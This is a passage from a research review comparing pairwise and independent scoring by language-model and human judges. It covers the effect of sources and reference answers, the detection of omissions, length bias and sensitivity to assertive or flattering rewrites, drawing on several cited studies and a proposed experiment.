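Comparisons that a candidate won were the least useful, and did no better than a majority vote over ordinary judgments. Zhang and colleagues observed that judges write little about a winner and criticize a loser in detail. This suggests that a rival should be at least as good as the answer being judged, because a win over a poor answer reveals little about the winner. Accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons up to 16, the most tested.

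Probably little of this improvement came from finding omissions. About half of it came from EvalBias, a benchmark focused on judges' biases, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. Gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 1.5 to 6.6 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making the judge harder to mislead.

In one example, judges had to assess two classifications of a tweet from someone thankful for the wonderful people in their life. One answer gave the correct label, "positive", but justified it by citing the words "grateful" and "amazing experiences", which weren't in the tweet. The other gave only the label. The ordinary judge preferred the longer answer and praised its explanation. After a comparison with a third answer revealed the invented words, the judge chose the shorter one. The third answer had helped expose an error of commission, not an omission, and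 the judge could have found it by rereading the tweet.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how thorough the judge's explanations were. With the extra comparisons, the explanations contained more points and covered more of the candidates' text. The count of points doesn't separate omissions from other criticisms, and the coverage measure can't capture omissions because a missing fact isn't part of a candidate's text.

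### The source or a reference answer

Kumar and colleagues varied what a judge sees while keeping the model, prompt and scoring the same. Their blind judge sees only the answer, and their informed judge also sees its source. They tested three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges that didn't see the document scored between 0.565 and 0.587, while the three that saw it scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The cheapest judge with the document did far better than the most expensive one without it.

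The source helped less in some cases, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues think the judge couldn't make good use of sources that long.

In the news-summary test, Gemini saw the article, a correct summary written by a person (the reference), both, or neither. Adding the reference undid most of the benefit of seeing the article. Precision in the table is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

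| Shown with the summary | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain. The share of correct sentences the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Its behavior with both texts was much closer to its behavior with the reference alone than with the article alone.

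The judge probably flagged sentences that the article supported but the reference didn't mention. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article. They didn't test that explanation.

The effect looks reliable for this judge and this collection of news summaries. Kumar and colleagues predicted it in writing before they had the results, and two repeats gave almost the same balanced accuracy (0.619 and 0.627). Their theory did less well elsewhere, since only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set.

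On questions with one correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor a reference answer, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the reference. Giving the judge both texts raised accuracy by 0.051 over the source alone. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats it, but the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

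Applying these results to omissions takes some inference. If judges treat a reference summary as the limit of what an answer may say, they may also expect an answer to include everything in it. A judge with an approved summary of the landlord's notice might then fault a tenant's summary for leaving out the sign in the hall. A reference should be safer when people agree on what an answer has to contain.

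Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing omissions when they separated questions that need every correct item in the answer from questions that need only one. The blind judge found 53% of the marked errors on the first type and 71% on the second. Seeing the source raised these figures by 39 and 25 percentage points. This suggests that the source helps more when an answer must be complete, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance (*p* = 0.052).

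#### Why an irrelevant text can seem to help

Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge the wrong source, taken from a different question. The share of real errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, but its false complaints per error-free answer also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9. The judge made more complaints overall, and some of the extra ones happened to match real errors. With the right source, it found 92% of errors and made only 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer.

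If a judge names more omissions when it sees a second answer, it may just be listing more possible faults. A test of comparative judging therefore needs cases where the second answer also lacks the missing fact, as well as complete answers in which the judge should find no omissions.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap between detection rates for wrongly included and omitted items was much smaller for GPT-5.1 than for the weaker models, with a ratio of about 1.5. They attribute this to GPT-5.1 suggesting additions more readily, not to it being better at finding the missing items.

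In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, a small model decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched a marked error, so the number of errors found also depends on that model's decisions. In a larger test that used this method, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%, but a stricter method based on quoted text showed no gain. The results on labelled claims don't depend on this matching.

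#### Shortening the source

Judges may not need the whole source to find errors of commission. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in the answer, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source.

This shortcut could fail badly for omissions. The answer makes no claim about an omitted fact, so the source sentence that states it may not be close to any claim, and the software could easily drop it. For answer A about the water, the software would look for sentences about Tuesday and the hours, and might discard the one about running the taps. If it also searched for the claims in a rival answer that mentions the taps, it could recover that sentence.

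#### Acting on the judge's complaints

A judge's complaints matter more when a system uses them to rewrite an answer. Kumar and colleagues gave each judge's report to the model that wrote the answers, let it revise them once, and checked the results automatically.

| Feedback before the revision | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
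| Results before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following task, the blind judge saw the answer but not the instructions. Acting on its reports fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had already met. Asking for a revision without any report fixed 98 and broke 56. When the judge saw the user's basic request but not the detailed requirements, acting on its reports still did harm.

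The informed judge's gains were small when Gemini was the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, the informed judge clearly improved results on all three tasks, while the blind judge still made them worse.

If a judge wrongly reports an omission, a system would add something the reader doesn't need. In the landlord example, that might be a harmless sentence about the sign in the hall. But a rival answer can also contain invented facts, and if the judge treats one of these as an omission, the system could copy it into a correct answer.

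### Two advocates

Debate experiments compare judges who hear one side with judges who hear two. In a debate, two language models argue for opposing answers, while in a consultancy one model argues for a single answer that may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that used both formats on a reading-comprehension task, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan and colleagues and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Kenton and colleagues. The second study found that judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. This suggests that a second text could help, but an opponent in a debate is trying to expose what the other side left out, while the writer of a rival answer is only trying to answer the question. Debaters may also help by quoting an article that the judge can't read, whereas a rival answer can't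 supply new evidence to a judge that already has the source. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best ones.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would take one answer with a planted omission and change only what the judge sees beside it. The judge would have the source in every version of the test. In the landlord example, the answer being judged would be A: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12."

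| Shown beside answer A | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | How often the judge finds the omission unaided |
| A complete rival | "No water on Tuesday between 9 and noon. Run your taps for five minutes before drinking." | Whether a rival with the missing fact helps |
| A rival with the same gap | "Expect no water on Tuesday between 9 and noon." | Whether any second answer makes the judge look harder |
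| A padded rival with the same gap | "A plumber is replacing a pipe, so there will be no water on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The caretaker will put a sign in the hall." | Whether the judge treats harmless extras as omissions |

The judge would say what, if anything, A should contain but leaves out. Someone who knows which fact is missing would then check whether the judge named it, and count any other omissions the judge claimed. The judge would also say which answer is better, so that the researchers could see how often it picks the complete answer without naming the taps as missing. The judge would need to see each pair in both orders.

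Suppose the judge named the missing fact 12% of the time when it saw answer A alone, 15% when it also saw a rival with the same gap, and 45% when it also saw a complete rival. The 3-point rise would come from having any second answer, and the other 30 points from the missing fact appearing in the rival. With 300 answers, the margin of error on those 30 points would be about 7 points. If the three rates were similar, a second answer would not be making the omission visible, even if the judge reliably preferred the complete rival.

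The researchers would also run every condition with a complete version of A. A judge that still claimed the taps were missing would be guessing from the rival instead of checking A. The padded rival tests whether the judge also wrongly faults A for leaving out the sign. If this happened often, it could cancel out the benefit of noticing the missing taps.

Fox and colleagues have released their medical notes with planted omissions, which provide much of the material for testing this. Their intact notes would work poorly as the second text, though, because they match the flawed ones almost word for word. Someone would have to write new notes from the same transcripts and check which facts each new note contains.

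None of the experiments on second texts combines all these conditions. Fu and colleagues checked whether models could name what was missing, but the second text was always the intact original. Xu and colleagues used differently worded rivals but had the judges choose a winner. Zhang and colleagues also measured only the choice between two candidates. Kumar and colleagues included the controls for irrelevant and misleading texts but did not plant omissions.

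## Head-to-head tests of the two methods

Unlike Xu and colleagues, several teams have run both methods on the same material. They measure how often the judge finds the better answer. In most of their tests, missing content is only one of many differences between the two answers.

### Legal work judged by lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparative judging against rubric scoring on 30 commercial law tasks, such as telling a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. It was prompted to aim for an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including completeness, and wrote 50 answers per level for each task. The answers therefore had an intended order that didn't depend on either method of judging.

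The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and used only one method. Some scored the three answers against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. Others chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

| Lawyers' results | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favored the higher level (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
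| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the right order, 0.5 if it swaps two neighbors and −1 if it reverses the order. The gap looks far bigger on this measure than in the first row because this measure pools the lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

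Pooling a similar number of rubric scores didn't help much, so random error can't have been the main problem. The criteria rarely separated answers of different levels. When Yang and colleagues checked each criterion separately, answers from different levels earned the same points about three quarters of the time. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these checks and fewer in 10.5%.

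This matters for omissions because the rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain. The researchers examined five rubrics with 84 items in total and matched 80% of the items to the six qualities, mostly to completeness. If excellent and intermediate answers usually did equally well on those items, the lawyers who preferred the excellent ones were probably responding to something else.

The test also changes two things at once. The lawyers who compared answers gave an overall judgment, while those who saw one answer at a time worked through a list of criteria. No one gave a single answer an overall score or compared two answers criterion by criterion. The result could mean that comparing beats scoring, that overall judgments beat these rubrics, or some of both.

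Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience gained least from comparing answers (55.7% when comparing, 50.6% with rubrics). That fits Hsee's view that comparison helps people less when they already know what counts as good. But these lawyers did no better than chance with rubrics, which suggests their expertise didn't make up for the lack of a second answer.

### Model judges on the same legal work

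All eight language models that judged the same material matched the intended order more often when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. The table shows the results for four of them, again counting ties as half.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

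With rubrics, these four judges did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues traced the problem for GPT-5.4 to deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. From the intermediate to the excellent level, the average points GPT-5.4 awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the average deduction grew faster, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had the lowest totals. The prompt told the judge to count every instance of a fault, so a longer answer had more chances to lose points.

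Removing the deductions closes the gap between GPT-5.4's rubric scores and its pooled comparisons. Taking the three pairs of levels together, its average rubric scores put two levels in the right order on 37% of tasks with deductions and 71% without, the same as for its pooled comparisons. For the lawyers, deductions made little difference.

The deductions may not have been mistakes. "Excellent" describes the quality the writer was told to aim for, and nobody checked that each excellent answer was better. A long answer that covers more law may also contain more false statements, and a judge may overlook them when it compares two long answers as a whole. GPT-5.4's comparisons may have matched the intended order partly because it didn't count the faults.

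In a further test, Claude's instructions mixed the levels, for example by calling for excellent precision but only intermediate completeness. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58%) than with independent scoring (45%).

### How much of the advantage was length

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

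To test how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. Claude left the excellent answer in each pair unchanged and rewrote the intermediate one to be longer by as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the rewritten answer would have about 3,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, and they chose it 43.7% of the time afterward.

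Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*:

before = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

after = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from 44% to 94%.

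The calculation assumes that rewriting an answer changes only its length. That is doubtful, especially for omissions, because a model that has to triple the length of an intermediate answer will probably add some of the points it had left out. The lawyers may have switched because they like long answers or because the rewritten answer was more complete, and Yang and colleagues accept that their method can't separate the two.

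The results by length gap count slightly against the second explanation. If lawyers had been noticing missing points, they should have found the better answer more easily when the two answers differed more in length. But in the original comparisons, they chose the higher-level answer almost as often in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gap (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). Yang and colleagues suggest that judges may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is.

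The reversal tested only lawyers, so it doesn't show how much of Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% depends on length. The researchers did check how well surface features, such as word count and the number of headings, predicted the choices of the lawyers and two model judges. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

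### Choosing between two chatbot answers

Landesberg ran a cleaner test of the format, with no rubric in either arm. In one arm, GPT-5 gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 100. In the other, it saw two answers together and replied A, B or tie. The test used 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. Landesberg used the dataset's quality score for each answer as the standard.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves. Suppose two answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.4. Picking at random gives 0.6 on average, and always picking the better one gives 0.8. If a judge's picks average 0.7 over many such pairs, then

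recovery = (0.7 − 0.6) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6) = 50%.

| GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last two rows show the same finding. If every pair has the same gap in quality, recovery equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share correct, counting ties as half correct. Both published figures match this formula to within rounding. Recovery nearly tripled partly because random guessing scores zero on that measure. The overall figures are also raised by 500 easy pairs in which one answer came from a system set up to be unhelpful.

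The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs in which the standard favored one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, about four fifths of the gain in accuracy came from pairs that had tied, and the rest came from pairs that the separate scores had put in the wrong order.

### Four candidates instead of two

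The advantage was much less certain when the judge had to pick the best of four answers. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg ranked the answers by the comparisons they won. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But hardly any of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

A stricter test, which ran all six comparisons for every prompt, came out the other way.

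| Recovery, best of four | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Four of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores. Landesberg concludes that comparing helps only when the individual verdicts are accurate enough for the task and the budget.

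The samples are small, though, and noise probably explains why both judges did worse with six comparisons than with four of the same six. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% from separate scores here, compared with 21.0% on the main set of 5,000 prompts, so something besides the format must have changed. This test is good reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets, but it's weak evidence that comparing does harm.

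Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the method. On the same 500 prompts, with four candidates each, recovery from separate scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

### Finer resolution or newly noticed content

When a comparison correctly breaks a tie between independent scores, the judge may have already perceived the difference but given both answers the same score. Or the second answer may have made it notice something new. Only the second explanation would support the claim that comparison exposes omissions.

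Landesberg leans towards the first, suggesting that much of the problem lies in the coarse scores. A direct check on this, rounding the scores to 20 steps, left recovery unchanged, but the result isn't informative because GPT-5 had used only about 20 different scores to begin with.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence, from judges that saw one answer at a time. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preference, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In 72% of those tied pairs, the better answer had the higher probability-weighted average score. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 35% of pairs tied, and the better answer had the higher average in 69% of them. Since the judges scored each answer without seeing the other, the information needed to tell the answers apart must already have been in their separate judgments.

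The same study compared the two methods directly on RewardBench. The table gives their accuracy with whichever prompt did better, the one that asked for written reasoning before the verdict or the one that didn't.

| Judge | Separate scores, most likely | Separate scores, averaged | Comparison, most likely verdict | Comparison, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
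| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 56.3% | 63.9% |

For GPT-4o, comparison was 4.6 points better than separate scoring when the researchers took the most likely verdict, and 2.5 points better when they averaged over the possible verdicts. Averaging gave the separate scores a finer scale, and nearly half of comparison's advantage disappeared. The three small models did better with separate scores either way. Wang and colleagues think a judge needs to be fairly capable to use the extra context. All four models are now old, and current judges are more likely to resemble GPT-4o than the small ones.

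A longer scale alone seems to achieve little. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate the two answers in each pair separately, first out of 5 and then out of 10. They report how often the answer GPT-4 preferred was rated higher than the other, and how often it was rated at least as high. The difference between these two figures is the tie rate.

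| Ratings of single answers | Out of 5 | Out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate, average of 12 judges | 53% | 36% |
| Tie rate, lowest to highest | 43% to 69% | 23% to 48% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, ties as half | 60.4% | 61.0% |

With the longer scale, all 12 judges produced fewer ties but barely improved at ordering the answers. In an extreme case, InternLM2.5-20B's tie rate fell from 69% to 34%, while its agreement with GPT-4 stayed at about 51%. Most of these judges ordered the previously tied answers almost at random.

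Girrbach and colleagues also found that weighting the ratings by their probabilities usually matched or beat the plain ratings out of 10, with gains of up to 5 points on average across their benchmarks. The information missing from a plain rating seems to lie in the judge's uncertainty between two numbers, which a longer scale doesn't capture well.

Landesberg tried a third way to break ties without a comparator, averaging five separate scores for each answer. On 500 prompts with four candidates each, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If the judge had already detected the differences between answers and rounding had only hidden them, averaging should have raised accuracy more.

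GPT-5's accuracy in the comparisons rose with the true gap, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones, which is another hint that resolution isn't the whole explanation. Rounding can explain a tie between two nearly equal answers, but it is a less natural explanation when one answer is much better, because a 20-step scale has plenty of room to separate them. In those cases the judge may have missed something when it saw each answer alone, though it may also just give 85 to anything that looks competent.

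Together, the results suggest that a substantial part of the gain from comparison is finer resolution, but they don't explain the rest. A direct test would average GPT-5's score probabilities for each answer in Landesberg's 3,662 tied pairs. If the averages ordered close to 78.5% of the pairs correctly, the second answer would have added only resolution. If they did much worse, it would have added something else, which could be content the judge noticed only by comparing the answers, or less noise, since a single comparison avoids the separate errors of two scores.

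A judge can also get some of the benefit of comparison from training, without seeing a second answer when it scores. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, an 8-billion-parameter judge was trained on both pairs and single items, then tested only on single items. Its F1 score averaged 90.4, 2.5 points higher than after training on single items alone, apparently because the contrast within pairs had taught it what to look for.

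### Computer code and Romanian documents

Two more studies used both methods on the same material, with less clear results.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested LLM judges on three programming tasks: translating code between languages, writing code from a description, and summarizing code. People scored 450 answers. The judges first scored answers separately. They then compared answers in pairs, choosing one or declaring a tie, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

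| GPT-4o as judge | Translation | Writing code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores: correlation with human scores | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Comparison: correct choices | 57% | 49% | 25% |
| Comparison: same verdict after swapping the order | 13% | 13% | 16% |

The study doesn't show which method was better, although the researchers describe the comparison results as disappointing. A correlation of 0.79 can't simply be converted into an accuracy to compare with 57%. The 13% in the last row is more worrying. A judge that guessed at random would repeat its verdict a third of the time, so the order of the answers often decided the outcome.

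In one of the study's examples, a judge detected lost content without a second answer. A C program generated random numbers from a fixed starting value, so it produced the same numbers on every run. The Python translation called a standard random function and never used the starting value. GPT-4o scored this translation without a competing one and flagged that it didn't preserve the original's purpose. It had the original program as a definite source to check against.

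*LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) comes closest to testing omissions. Creanga and Dinu took 100 passages from Romanian government documents and had Gemini write a question about each, a complete answer, and a deliberately evasive or partial one. Two native speakers chose the better answer in each pair. Model judges then either scored the two answers separately from 0 to 10 or compared them. The researchers repeated the test on an English dataset.

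| Agreement with people on complete and evasive answers | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Romanian | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Romanian | 83% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Romanian | 76% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 70% | 82% |

Comparison did better in five of the six cases, by 4 points on average across all six. Creanga and Dinu also tested faithfulness, using pairs in which the model had written one answer with the document and the other from memory. On these pairs, the average difference between the methods was less than half a point. This is the pattern to expect if a second answer helps judges see what is missing more than what is false.

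This result is weak evidence, because a 7-point difference on 100 pairs is only seven pairs. Some of the difference may also come from ties, which are possible with separate scores but not with a forced choice. And an evasive answer is a kind of omission that is very easy to notice. "Please consult the relevant authority" looks unhelpful even without a second answer for comparison, while a summary that leaves out one deadline looks fine.

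On a third measure in the study, the judge had to prefer a relevant passage over the same passage with an unrelated page added. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly on only 8% of the Romanian pairs when it compared them, far below chance, and on none when it scored them separately. It must have systematically preferred the padded version or misread the task.

### The results side by side

| Material | Judge | What else differed between the arms | Outcome |
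|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work (Yang and colleagues) | 51 lawyers | Rubric for single answers, overall choice for pairs; better answers were longer | Comparison better, 66.9% to 54.2% |
| The same legal work | Eight language models | The same, and rubric deductions lowered GPT-5.4's scores for better answers | Comparison better for all eight |
| Pairs of chatbot answers (Landesberg) | GPT-5 | Scale of 0 to 100 against A, B or tie | Comparison better, 80.6% to 60.5% |
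| Sets of four chatbot answers (Landesberg) | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 | Comparison used over twice the tokens | Separate scores better, on small samples |
| RewardBench (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o and three small models | Comparison ran in both orders | Comparison better for GPT-4o, worse for the small models |
| Programming tasks (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o and others | Different measures of success | No direct answer |
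| Complete and evasive answers (Creanga and Dinu) | Three Gemini models | Separate scores could tie | Comparison better in five of six cases |

When a capable judge has only two answers to evaluate, comparing them usually identifies the better one more often than scoring them separately, but the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. The largest gaps appear where separate scoring was handicapped, for example by frequent ties or an unhelpful rubric, and they shrink when researchers fix the problem.

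### What a correct choice leaves open

None of these results shows that a judge detected an omission. A judge that picks the more complete of two answers 80% of the time might detect the missing fact in 60% of pairs and choose at random in the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Or it might never detect a missing fact and always pick the longer answer, if the longer answer is more complete in 80% of pairs.

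A wrong choice is just as ambiguous. A judge may notice that one legal memo leaves out a filing deadline and still prefer it because the other memo misstates the law. Scoring that choice against the preferred order makes it look as if the judge missed the omission.

Pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete would distinguish the first two judges. Yang and colleagues' length reversal was a step in this direction, but they didn't check which of the rewritten answers were still less complete.

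The judges' reasons would be more direct evidence. In Landesberg's comparisons, GPT-5 had to give only a verdict and a confidence rating. In JudgmentBench, both the lawyers and the models could comment on each answer, but the headline results count only their choices. Researchers could check any comments against the rubric items that the losing answer failed. If the comments named those items, that would suggest that comparison helps judges notice what an answer left out, as its supporters claim.

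## What comparison adds to the judge's biases

A judge that compares two answers may choose the better one only because it is longer or sounds more confident. Researchers can test for this by changing something irrelevant in an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for both comparative and independent scoring. It uses the term "distracted evaluation" for cases where a judge told to assess one quality changes its verdict because of an unrelated "distractor" feature, such as a confident tone.

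### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

The team had a language model rewrite answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep every fact, number and mistake. One question was how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The original answer was 15, but the correct answer is 38. The assertive version called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded, and the flattering one thanked the user for an interesting problem before giving the same number.

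The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. Four judges, two Llama and two Qwen models, first gave verdicts on pairs of original answers. The researchers then rewrote the answer the judge had liked less and asked again. If the judge preferred the rewritten answer, they counted that as a flip. For comparisons, the judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. For independent scoring, it rated each answer from 1 to 7.

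Another test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both answers in each pair followed all the rules, and the judge was told to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, comparison | Flips, separate scores | Ties on equal answers, comparison | Ties on equal answers, separate scores |
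|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, against 9% of separate scores. The larger judges did no better than the small ones.

The kind of rewriting made almost no difference. Comparisons flipped in 35.5% of cases for assertive rewrites, 35.2% for wordy ones and 34.9% for flattering ones. One possible reason such different changes had nearly the same effect is that any rewriting helped, since OpenAI's o3-mini did it and writes better than most of the chatbots behind the original answers. The test didn't include a neutral paraphrase, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the distractors.

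Tripathi and colleagues also added the distractor, a more assertive tone, to answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and paired each with an answer that followed every rule. Both methods usually identified the better answer when the tone was unchanged. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate when the worse answer broke one or two rules, but hardly changed separate scores.

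The researchers also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on separate scores changed less.

### Robust or merely blunt?

Separate scores may resist distractors for the same reason that they miss real differences, because small changes in the judge's opinion don't change the number. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never be distracted, but it would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

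This objection is serious because of how Tripathi and colleagues counted flips. They counted one only when the rewritten answer overtook the other, so a rise from 5 to 6 that tied the scores didn't count. Comparisons rarely end in ties, so a similar change in the judge's opinion was more likely to count as a flip there.

The flip rate also depends on whether it includes pairs that tied before any rewriting, which couldn't flip because neither answer was liked less. The paper's description of the test doesn't cover these pairs. If 60 of 100 pairs tied at the start and 9 of the other 40 flipped, the flip rate would be 9% with the ties included and 22.5% without them.

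Tripathi and colleagues describe using probability-weighted scores, which should rarely tie, yet they report identical scores for 85% to 93% of pairs. They presumably rounded the scores before counting ties. A tie was correct on those pairs, but the same rounding would hide a small real difference.

The rule-breaking answers are the study's best evidence against the objection. Separate scores still ranked the compliant answer higher, which a judge that gave everything a 6 couldn't have done. But breaking a formatting rule is a fairly obvious fault. The leaderboard result is less reassuring. Separate scores put GPT-4 near the bottom of the six chatbots even though it was one of the strongest, so that ranking is inaccurate even if it is stable.

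*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, supports the objection more clearly. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave identical scores to a recording and a copy 6 decibels louder, but leaned towards the louder copy when it compared them, a preference its separate scores had not shown. All five judges that compared clips leaned the same way, choosing the louder one 57.8% of the time on average, counting ties as half.

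A fair test therefore has to measure whether a judge ignores changes that don't matter and notices those that do. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both by having seven judges grade scientific claims before and after small edits. Three people had independently checked which edits changed how much a claim asserted. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Among the meaningful edits that were omissions, judges reacted to 37.9% of those that removed the conditions under which a result held and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". So a judge's resistance to irrelevant changes is weak evidence that it would notice a missing fact.

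### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

Finer scores would help answer the objection, because rounding could no longer hide the judge's preferences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) used probability-weighted averages of the scores on 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and on the 319 pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it.

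| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, separate scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better with comparison on the ordinary pairs and worse with it on the adversarial ones. The paper gives conflicting figures for a fifth judge, Llama 3.1, so the table leaves it out. On MT-Bench, comparison beat separate scoring by 5 to 17 points, but the separate scores there were whole numbers and could tie.

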